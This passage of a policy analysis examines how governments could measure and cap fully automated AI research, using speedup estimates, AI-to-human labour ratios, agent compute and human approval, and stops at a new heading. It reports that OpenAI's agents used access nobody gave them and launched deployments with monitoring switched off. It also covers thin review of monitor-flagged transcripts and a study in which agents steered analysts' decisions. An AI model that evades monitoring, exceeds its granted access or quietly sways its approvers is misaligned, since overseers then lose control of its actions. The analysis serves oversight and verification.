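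This is probably somewhat too low, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. If AI was already making them 10 per cent faster, the speedup over a human-only baseline is roughly 1.75. METR also judged that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Still, it is quite possible that progress at Anthropic has doubled without AI accounting for the full doubling.

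METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train AI on. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again very recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

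Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He has a point, and it creates a serious problem for any threshold based on speedup, because a rival could learn how to speed up from the same evidence that would convince it that a developer had or had not done so.

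### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's statements changed considerably in the second half of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, read by METR, that was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that a true factor above two was "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

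METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

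In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's assessment on 5 November gave 1.9. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in the amended prospectus that it had met its threshold of a doubling.

Some of the apparent takeoff in the company's research over a few months has more ordinary explanations. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The prospectus, unlike the cards, relied on expectations about future models. A company that goes from 1.97 to 2 has also barely changed, even if it has to describe itself differently afterwards.

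Expected and observed acceleration can differ because a new model affects research only after researchers start using it. In its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) therefore considered separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research while Anthropic was developing the model and whether using the finished model would do so now. A treaty would have to specify which of these counts. Even then, an estimate between 1.5 and 2.8 cannot settle whether a developer has passed 2. Governments would quote the lower end if they wanted to avoid sabotage and the upper end if they were looking for a reason to act.

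### If all the staff left

A speedup threshold would also be a poor marker of full automation, whatever number the states chose. Suppose that in laboratory A, AI instantly does 85 per cent of the work and people do the 15 per cent that AI can't do. If compute isn't a limit, the team works 6.7 times as fast as it would without AI. In laboratory B, agents do everything, but no faster than the people they replaced, so the speedup is 1. Only laboratory B is fully automated, but laboratory A has a much higher speedup.

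In the bottleneck formula, p equals 1 when AI does all the work, so S equals s, the speed of the agents. Full automation is therefore compatible with any multiplier. With compute fixed, agents twice as productive as the staff they replaced would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4, while the supervised team in the first example reached 2.1. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that research might accelerate a great deal before it was fully automated. For the same reason, METR's doubling doesn't show how close Anthropic is to running without people. thezvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

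A staff-removal test reverses the comparison and counts a developer's research as fully automated if dismissing all its technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 per cent. Laboratory A fails because nobody would be left to do the 15 per cent, while laboratory B passes. Clymer and colleagues use a milder version in their Threshold One, which compares losing the agents with losing half of the technical staff.

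This test is much closer to what "fully automated" means, but its tolerance of 25 per cent is loose. If progress depends equally on labour and compute, a laboratory can lose 44 per cent of its effective labour before progress slows by a quarter, because the square root of 0.56 is 0.75. The laboratory could therefore pass while people contributed more than two-fifths of the research effort, provided that the agents could carry on with the rest. The test also needs to specify how long the agents must work without people, because they might keep going for a month on plans people had left and then run out of good ideas.

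The staff-removal test also measures what a company's AI could do, whereas full automation is defined by how the company uses it. A company that could do without its researchers but kept them in charge out of caution would pass the test, and a rival might wrongly treat it as fully automated.

No developer will dismiss its researchers to see how much its agents can do alone, or give up AI for a year to measure how much it speeds up research. Ordinary events could offer hints. A developer's records will show how much work stops when an outage takes its agents offline for two days, and how much continues when most of its staff are away for a holiday. But a two-day outage mainly measures disruption, since people who expected to work without AI would organise themselves differently. It would be more informative to leave one line of research entirely to agents for two or three months and compare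 the results with those of similar projects that people supervised. Only the developer could run this experiment, though, and a developer under threat of sabotage would have a strong incentive to choose a line of research where the agents were likely to fail.

### Choosing a flattering baseline

Nobody can observe progress without AI, so a state that had to report a speedup would probably compare its developers with some earlier period, and it would have a lot of freedom to choose that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The best score on Epoch's index then began to rise about 90 per cent faster. Suppose a developer's scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year from then until October 2025, and now rise by 30 points a year. The state could report a speedup of 3 times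 if it used the first period as its baseline, or about 1.6 times if it used the second.

| Baseline | Points a year | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Average of the two earlier periods | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 19 | 1.6 |

Depending on the baseline, the developer is well over, barely over or well under a threshold of 2. A government protecting the developer would choose the most recent period, and could justify the choice because the methods of that time were closest to today's. But researchers were also using more AI by then, so the baseline would be less human and the speedup would look smaller. Leaving out unreleased models would lower the measured speedup further.

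A baseline that moves forward every year would hide even more of the speedup. If progress gets 1.4 times as fast each year, the state can report 1.4 every time and never reach 2, even though its developers are progressing 2.7 times as fast after three years as at the start.

Both states could fix the period and the index in advance as a counting rule, so that neither could change them later. A fixed period would prevent the worst manipulation, but the measured speedup would still include the effects of everything that had changed since then, including chips and staff. It also wouldn't work for a laboratory founded in 2026, which has no earlier record and has never done research without AI. The two governments would have to use another company's record as the baseline, and they would disagree about which one.

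## The ratio of AI to human research labour

The labour ratio is the amount of AI research work divided by the amount of human research work. It needs no human-only baseline, so even a new laboratory can calculate it, for example by counting its agents and its staff. But both amounts must be in the same unit, and agents and people have no natural unit in common. Governments could count agents, the hours they run, the tokens they generate, the jobs they complete or the human hours they replace.

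### One day's work in several units

Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers who work eight hours a day and 30,000 agents that run around the clock. The ratio of agents to researchers is 15 to 1. The agents run for 720,000 hours a day and the researchers work for 16,000, so the ratio by hours is 45 to 1. If only a tenth of the agent hours produce work that somebody accepts, the ratio of those hours to human hours is 4.5 to 1.

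Calculating the ratio in the other units requires a few more invented numbers. Each agent generates 50,000 tokens an hour. The 72,000 useful agent hours produce 24,000 accepted jobs, each of which would have taken a person four hours, and people finish another 3,000 jobs themselves. Without the agents, people would have done only a quarter of those 24,000 jobs.

| Unit | AI to human |
|---|---|
| Hours running | 45 to 1 |
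| Tokens, at 500,000 to a human working day | 36 to 1 |
| Number of agents and people | 15 to 1 |
| Accepted jobs | 8 to 1 |
| Human hours replaced | 6 to 1 |
| Hours running that yield accepted work | 4.5 to 1 |
| Human hours replaced, for jobs people would have done anyway | 1.5 to 1 |

The number of agents depends on how the software divides up a job. An agent that passes parts of its job to nine helpers counts as ten agents, even if the total work is the same. Counting running hours instead avoids that problem, but the hours fall when agents get faster. If new chips let the same agents do the same work in half the time, a ratio of 45 drops to 22.5.

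Token counts don't depend on speed, but they rise when a model reasons at greater length about the same job. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token output was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025 in its research department, and 13 times higher in its legal department. Part of the increase came from staff switching from chatbots to agents, which generate far more text, so it is a poor measure of how much more work got done.

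Counting the human hours replaced comes closest to what people usually mean by labour, but it requires estimating how long each job would have taken and deciding who did it. OpenAI found that in the six months before September 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If an engineer spends an hour steering an agent through a six-hour task, the agent has replaced only five hours of her time. Accepted work can also turn out to be bad. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that people may need to make substantial corrections to apparently finished assignments.

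### What OpenAI means by an agent workday

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. To turn that into a ratio, a rival would need to know how many people do the same kind of work and whether the 30,000 include agents waiting for instructions. If they do, and the agents are idle 80 per cent of the time, as Anthropic estimates for its Claude sessions, only about 6,000 are busy at any moment.

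OpenAI publishes the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organisation. It counts every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, whatever the agent achieves, so an agent that runs day and night supplies three workdays a day. The ratio was below 1 before June 2026, 3.1 by mid-August and 5.7 in November. A ratio of 5.7 means 45.6 hours of agent running time for each human workday, or about two agents running round the clock for each researcher.

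Even this fairly simple unit is ambiguous. Pistillo and colleagues give the 5.7 figure per researcher per day in one place and per workday of human labour in another. If researchers work ten hours a day, 5.7 per researcher is only about 4.6 per eight-hour workday. iXBT's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, describes the agent workday as eight hours of continuous work, while OpenAI's September definition refers only to "total agent runtime". If runtime included waiting, and agents spent four-fifths of it waiting, the ratio would be about 1.1 when counting only the time they spent working.

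OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A narrower definition would count less human labour and so raise the ratio. Complete records of agent use would also raise it, because OpenAI's figures cover most but not all of that use.

An average can also hide how unevenly people use agents. According to iXBT, over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. If one researcher in ten used 48 agent workdays a day and the others used one each, the average would still be 5.7. A rival would probably care more about the heaviest user's work than about the average.

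### How many people the agents are worth

A survey at OpenAI offers a rough way to convert running time into human labour. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In OpenAI's summary, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount.

Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are about as useful as 100 without. The agents do the work of 40 people, so the ratio of AI to human labour is about 0.67 to 1. OpenAI's ratio by running time is more than eight times as high, so an agent workday would be worth about an eighth of a human one.

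I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. Staff were answering a hypothetical question, and they may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues. They might also have expected that losing their agents would disrupt three months of work planned around those agents. Still, the gap is large enough that only severe errors of this kind would close it. The answer also puts OpenAI just short of Threshold One, which Clymer and colleagues set at half of the technical staff.

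### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Pistillo and colleagues argue that any ratio of AI to human labour is now likely to be "bloated", because agents work fast and companies use many of them. Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI claims to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem about these equations with a computer-checked proof. It ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and they generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much text.

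Other conversions give very different answers. If all the agents ran throughout the project, they supplied 110,000 agent workdays, or 440 years of work at 250 days a year. If 500,000 tokens count as one human working day, the project represents just over 1,000 years of work.

If the proof holds up, the agents did something that mathematicians had failed to do for decades, and there may be no number of ordinary working days equivalent to that. But the example also shows that the ratio may have little to do with AI research. At a developer with 2,000 researchers, a project of this size would add 15 to the ratio for less than four days, so a ratio of 5.7 would rise to 20.7 and then fall back. Since the agents were doing mathematics, the developer's AI research could be exactly as automated as before.

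### Why no ratio marks full automation

The ratio of AI to human research labour rises without limit as human labour falls towards zero, so no particular value corresponds to full automation. AI accounts for about 98 per cent of the hours at 45 to 1 and 99.9 per cent at 1,000 to 1, but the few remaining human hours may be those spent deciding what to build.

Suppose that 29,000 of the invented developer's agents rerun tests, adjust settings and write summaries that few people read, while 20 of its researchers choose all the experiments. Switching off those agents would slow the work a little, but it would soon stop without the 20 researchers. A second laboratory's research could be fully automated with only one agent for every two people, if 50 agents did all the research and its 100 researchers now only wrote reports for the board.

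Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck might barely change the measures, even if it greatly sped up progress. If the 20 people who choose experiments handed the job to agents and left, the ratio measured in hours would rise only from 45 to about 45.5.

The ratio also does not show whether the amount of AI or human labour has changed. It doubles if a developer runs twice as many agents or dismisses half of its staff, and a rival might reasonably respond differently to the two. Governments should therefore exchange separate figures for AI and human labour, if they exchange them at all.

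### Headcount, time and money

Chan and colleagues propose several measures that don't require valuing an hour of an agent's work. The simplest is the number of researchers, broken down by team and seniority, excluding business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Companies already keep these records. Outsiders can also estimate some of the figures from sources such as LinkedIn, so a foreign government could do some checking of its own.

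A fall in headcount could mean that fewer people can now do the same research, but it could also follow a funding cut or a change of strategy. Headcount may even rise shortly before full automation, because while research still depends on people for some tasks, AI makes each person more productive and therefore more worth hiring. A government that relied on layoffs as a warning could therefore respond too late.

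Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how researchers spend their time, using software that recognises what is on their screens. The software would separate ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, from prompting agents and checking their output. A shift towards directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the records would show which tasks people still do. But the software would miss thinking done away from a screen, such as on a walk, and staff may object to it.

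The share of time spent on agents could also fall late in the process. If agents took over their own supervision and the remaining people spent all day designing experiments, the recorded share would be zero. Hiring people to write code by hand would also lower it, as would giving reviewers another title. Suppose 2,000 researchers spend on average 60 per cent of their time on agents, and 500 of them only review agents' work. If the company reclassifies those 500 as quality-control staff, or replaces them with contractors whose time it doesn't track, the figure for the other 1,500 is 47 per cent.

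The third measure is the capital share, which is spending on compute for research as a percentage of all research spending, including wages. It should rise as machines replace staff. It is easy to calculate from company accounts, and standard tax definitions of research could make the figures more comparable between companies. But it also rises if a developer pays for a larger training run, wastes compute or has to pay more for chips. A developer that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80 per cent. If the price of compute halves, the share falls to 67 per cent even though the agents do the same work.

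Staffing decisions affect these measures differently. In the next table, the developer with 2,000 researchers has the budget just described, so each researcher costs $500,000 a year. The contractors do the same work at the same cost as the employees they replace, but the developer counts only employees as researchers.

| Change | Researchers | AI to human, by hours | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
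| None | 2,000 | 45 to 1 | 80% |
| Hire 500 researchers | 2,500 | 36 to 1 | 76% |
| Replace 1,000 researchers with contractors | 1,000 | 90 to 1 | 80% |
| Give 1,000 product engineers the title of researcher | 3,000 | 30 to 1 | 73% |

A state that wanted its developer to look less automated would choose the new job titles, because they cost nothing. Replacing employees with contractors raises the measured ratio of AI to human labour, and a rival watching headcount might mistake ordinary outsourcing for a large step towards automation. The capital share stays the same only if the accounts include contractors' fees in research spending. Counting people by whether they do research, regardless of employer or title, could prevent both distortions, but inspectors would then need records of what each person did.

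## Computing power used by internal research agents

Computing power is harder to relabel than staff. Every research agent runs on chips that someone had to make, buy and power. Because chips are so expensive, developers probably also keep careful records of how they use them, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out. A government could therefore limit the compute that agents use without assessing how useful the agents are, much as arms-control treaties limit things that inspectors can count.

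Legislators already use compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure.

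These thresholds count the operations used to train a model, so they don't capture the compute that research agents use when the model runs. A developer can run one copy of a model or a million without changing its training compute. As Chan and colleagues note, California's law also requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but that duty doesn't depend on how many agents a developer runs.

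Research-agent compute is the number of chip-hours, or of operations, that a developer uses to run research agents in a given period. A developer that runs them on 5,000 chips throughout a 30-day month uses 3.6 million chip-hours. If it owns 200,000 chips, the agents' share is 2.5 per cent. That share would halve if the developer bought another 200,000 chips for other work, even though the agents were doing as much as before, so a threshold should use the absolute amount.

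### From chips to agents

A rival that knows how many chips a developer has can estimate how many agents those chips could run, but the calculation takes several steps and some of the inputs are guesses.

1. Nvidia rates its B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second at eight-bit precision.
2. Chips rarely get near their rated speed when they generate text. At an assumed 20 per cent, the B200 performs 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
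3. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. Developers rarely disclose the size of their best models. With an assumed 200 billion parameters in use, each token takes 4 × 10^11 operations, so the chip can process 2,250 tokens a second, or 8.1 million an hour.
4. Agents also have to read files, logs and messages. If reading takes half of the chip's capacity, about 4 million tokens an hour are left for writing.
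5. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote in 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem come to about 148,000 tokens per agent per hour. This is only a rough average, because the company moved agents onto the problem during the run, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

Dividing 4 million by 148,000 gives about 27 agents per chip. At that rate, OpenAI's 10,000 agents would have needed only about 365 chips. Under the same assumptions, about 96,000 agents running for a year would use 10^26 operations. This equals California's threshold for training a model, but none of those operations would count towards it.

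The project's cost suggests that 27 agents per chip may be far too high. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it was $2 million, and a chip costs $4 an hour to run, the project used 500,000 chip-hours. That is about 5,700 chips for 88 hours, or fewer than two agents per chip. The model may be much larger than assumed, or the chips may have been idle much of the time. The executives may also have meant the price a customer would pay. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens, the total for all the problems OpenAI tried, would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier-Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million.

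So even a rival that knew the exact number of chips could be wrong about the number of agents by a factor of 15. The number of agents can also be a poor measure of what they achieve. OpenAI says that nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They might have needed four chips by the first calculation and about 57 by the second. Any cap that allowed ordinary engineering would also allow a project of that size.

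### One set of chips, many uses

A developer can use the same chips to serve customers and run research agents at different times of day. Chan and colleagues divide a developer's compute into evaluation, experiments, internal use of models, serving customers and several stages of training. They think the main difficulty is sorting work into these categories, and suggest one program to label each job sent to the chips and another to label the logs of internal agents. Developers organise their research differently, so two companies could put the same job in different categories.

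Experiments are the hardest compute to classify. Suppose an agent spends ten hours supervising a test on 64 chips. At 27 agents per chip, the agent uses about 0.37 chip-hours and its test uses 640, more than 1,700 times as much. If the rule excludes experiments, it misses nearly all the compute the agent controls. But if it includes every experiment an agent started, it also counts tests that a scientist designed and merely told the agent to launch.

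A workable rule might treat the main uses as follows.

| Use of the chips | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Running agents that do research | Count in full |
| Experiments that agents choose and start | Count, but report separately |
| Experiments and training runs that people choose | Leave out |
| Generating training data, or practice attempts in reinforcement learning | Leave out the bulk generation, but count the agents that plan it |
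| AI systems that monitor research agents | Leave out, but publish the amount |
| Serving customers | Leave out, unless the customer is the developer's own research staff or a contractor working for them |

Models generate so much text for practice that including it would obscure how much computing power the agents use. Counting the monitors would make a developer look more automated whenever it watched its agents more closely. The exception for customers is meant to prevent a developer from having its researchers use the public version of its product and reporting their agents as ordinary sales.

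### How developers divide their compute

The best-known public estimate of how compute is split between research and serving users is out of date. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research money probably paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. The estimate has no separate figure for research agents, which mattered much less in 2024. Chan and colleagues also warn that estimates based on spending can't show much detail.

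OpenAI has since published figures for its researchers' use of agents, valued at the prices its customers pay. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used about $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. By November, the reported figures were $2,400 and $23,000. At $50 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 48 million tokens, which would occupy one chip for half the day by the first calculation above. But if customers' prices only just covered the cost of chips at $4 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 600 chip-hours, or 25 chips running all day. If 2,000 researchers each used the median amount, the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 50,000 chips.

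The median dollar value of agent use quadrupled in those three months, while agent workdays per human workday less than doubled, from 3.1 to 5.7. The difference may arise partly because the first figure is a median and the second is an average, but agents may also have started using more compute per hour, or researchers may have switched to a more expensive model. Dollar figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and a developer could lower its reported use by cutting its prices.

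Agents may be important even if they use only a small share of a developer's compute. In the OpenAI survey about giving up headcount, research staff also said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months. This suggests that staff value agents much more than the agents' compute use might imply.

Developers could report the split far more accurately than outsiders can estimate it. However, Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, because it shows how a company's resources compare with its competitors' and how productively it uses them. They suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. An industry total would protect each company, but it would also hide the figures for a particular developer that worried a rival state.

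Comparing the computing power used by internal agents with the computing power used to serve customers would help distinguish automation from a company's general growth. If both double, the company may simply have grown. But the comparison can mislead, because a developer that loses half of its customers will seem to have shifted towards internal agents even if those agents use no more computing power than before.

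### A fixed cap allows more agents every year

If two governments capped research agents at 10,000 chips per developer, each developer could run about 270,000 agents at 27 per chip. If the compute needed for the same work then fell to a third each year, the cap would allow three times as much work after one year and nine times as much after two, equivalent to about 2.4 million of the original agents. Developers could do this without breaking the agreement. A developer could instead use the savings to run the same number of agents on a better model, so that each agent did more.

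Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The compute needed to *run* a model may fall at a different rate. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, so the drop in price is probably larger than the gain in efficiency.

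There may be no single rate, because efficiency gains can vary with the amount of computation. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They also point out that an accurate estimate could require a company to train models it has no other use for.

An indexed cap, which falls automatically each year, would correct for much of the drift, but only if the governments guessed the rate well. This table shows how much agent work each kind of cap would allow after two years, compared with the start.

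| Actual efficiency gain each year | Fixed cap | Cap cut to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 0.36 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | The same |
| 5.3 times | 28 times | 3.1 times |

If efficiency grew slowly, the indexed cap would force developers to give up almost two-thirds of their agents' work, but the fixed cap does much worse when efficiency grows fast.

States could revise the cap periodically to reflect new evidence. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year. Rival states have no such common authority, and any state that benefited from an outdated cap could refuse to revise it. They would also need data that developers guard closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

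A better arrangement is probably a cap that falls by an agreed factor each year unless both governments approve a different one. The cap would then keep falling if either government refused to negotiate. The agreement should also count operations rather than chip-hours, because newer chips do more in an hour. It should specify the precision of those operations, because a chip such as the B200 can perform about twice as many four-bit operations per second as eight-bit ones.

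### Compute that agents can use without approval

Two developers could use the same amount of compute to run 30,000 agents each, even if one developer's agents wait for orders and the other's plan their own research. Pistillo and colleagues propose a more selective measure, which is how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. They also propose tracking agents' access to training runs and to the tests developers use to evaluate models.

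Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that people have told to make code run faster on chips with one that can design new kinds of model. The first can make only operational decisions, while the second could influence how its successor is trained and tested. But an agent with good ideas still needs compute to test them. They cite leading researchers who think that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than is being made today.

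The share of a developer's experimental compute that agents allocate is a closer measure of full automation than the total compute they use, because it depends on whether people still approve the research. It also has a natural upper limit of 100 per cent, which a fully automated laboratory would reach. If agents allocate 3,000 of the 60,000 chips that a developer uses for experiments, the share is 5 per cent.

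OpenAI's mathematics project shows the difference between the compute that research agents use and the compute they can allocate. People chose the problems, moved agents from one to another and decided to concentrate on Navier-Stokes after seeing the Euler result. The agents would have used a very large amount of compute during those 88 hours. The amount they could allocate would have been much lower, depending on how freely they could run code.

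The rule would have to account for agents that pool their chips. If each agent may use ten chips without asking, 1,000 agents that coordinate can run an experiment on 10,000 chips, so Pistillo and colleagues want the measure to cover groups as well as single agents. The rule would also have to account for block grants. If a manager gives a team of agents 10,000 chips for a month and never looks at what they run, all 10,000 should count as discretionary, because she approved the budget but none of the experiments.

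Developers could start with what Chan and colleagues call permission lists, which set out what agents may do and how much human review each action needs. Companies that use research agents have to make these choices anyway. The lists may not match practice, however, because staff can easily grant exceptions or approve requests with little thought. Agents may also use access that nobody gave them. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Records of who or what started each job would therefore be better evidence of practice than the lists.

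A foreign government could see very little of this. It might estimate from a data centre's power supply that the site draws 100 megawatts, enough for 50,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. Those chips could be running more than a million research agents, or none. Even if the government learned that agents were using half the chips, it could not tell from the power draw whether a person had approved every experiment or the agents had chosen them all.

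## Nominal human approval and other ways to stay below the line

The definition of fully automated AI research excludes any human approval, so a single approver is enough to keep a project outside it. If the invented developer whose agents complete 24,000 jobs a day keeps just one employee to press an "approve" button, she has 1.2 seconds for each job in an eight-hour day. A person has formally approved everything, but the research would proceed the same way if a timer pressed the button. This is nominal sign-off, or approval without independent judgment.

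The Beijing red line has the same gap, because it doesn't specify what a person giving "explicit human approval" has to know. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless, and that a laboratory can respect the red line only if its people understand what they approve. Diplomats have had similar trouble with "meaningful human control" over weapons.

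### What people still do

Pistillo and colleagues write that people can take part in AI research by doing the work, reviewing it or making the decisions. Doing the work includes writing code, preparing training data and supplying the scores a model learns from. Leading companies seem close to handing all of this to AI. Reviewing means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. AI monitors now do most of the watching, but there is little public data on the quality checks.

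People still choose the direction of research. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees authorise steps that would be hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model or relaxing the oversight of agents. Anthropic found a similar division of labour among users of its coding agent, who decide what to build while the agent decides how to build it.

A developer can fake any of these kinds of involvement by having someone type one line of code, read one log in a million, or sign a proposal that an agent wrote. Fake approval is the hardest to detect, because a genuine decision may also take only a minute and leave no record except a signature.

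### How much people review

According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of sessions, so the researchers estimated it from other figures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million, on the company's most-used internal platform.

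These figures cover only safety monitoring. They don't include a researcher who reads her own agent's results before using them, so they don't show that people approve research blindly. Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts might be enough if the monitors picked the right 50. But AI also filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before anyone reads them. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated either that step or the human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

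Public code gives some idea of how ordinary review has changed. Bodkin and colleagues studied changes to AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. In mid-2026, as in early 2024, people formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36 per cent on changes with detectable AI use. People still carried out the formal review, but apparently with less attention. However, longer code may need fewer comments per line, and frontier developers may work differently from open projects.

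Companies also have a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic reports that waiting takes up 80 per cent of the time in Claude's sessions, so a ten-hour session would take two hours without it. This isn't evidence of careless approval, since people may be thinking during that time, or asleep. In a safety report on an earlier model, however, Anthropic warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

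### Experts who follow the agent

Giving approvers more time might not make them independent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 61 analysts whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme. The analysts had experience working out cause and effect from data. Fifty used Claude Code and eleven chose to work without an agent, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

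Each analyst made four choices, each between two reasonable methods. One choice, described in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know it favoured either. The agent had to argue for that method without distorting the data and give way if the evidence went against it.

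The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Because of the coin flip, an agent with no influence would have matched them about half the time, whatever they preferred. The result is consistent with the agent settling 72 per cent of the choices and matching the analysts by luck on half of the remaining 28 per cent. Agreement ranged from 81 per cent on which farms to include to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

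The analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent credited it. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. An inspector would therefore learn little by asking approvers whether they had made up their own minds.

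The study has serious limits as evidence about AI laboratories. It covered one task, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*. Both options were always defensible, so analysts who were persuaded by the agent's argument made no mistake by following it. Analysts with agents also made serious errors less often (three of 50, compared with six of the 11 without), although those who chose to work alone had less experience on average. Keeping agents' advice from approvers could make their decisions worse.

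The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, against 36 per cent when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on a broader measure of the recommendation was not statistically significant at the usual level in the main analysis (p = 0.069, one-tailed). By that stage the analysts had numerical results and a stated target to compare them with. This suggests approvers would be harder to sway if a developer set its criteria before seeing a proposal, though an agent could still influence how people calculated the numbers.

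People may also follow wrong advice. TecnoAndroid describes five other experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions on difficult questions. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Skill may not offer much protection. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

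### Planting flawed proposals

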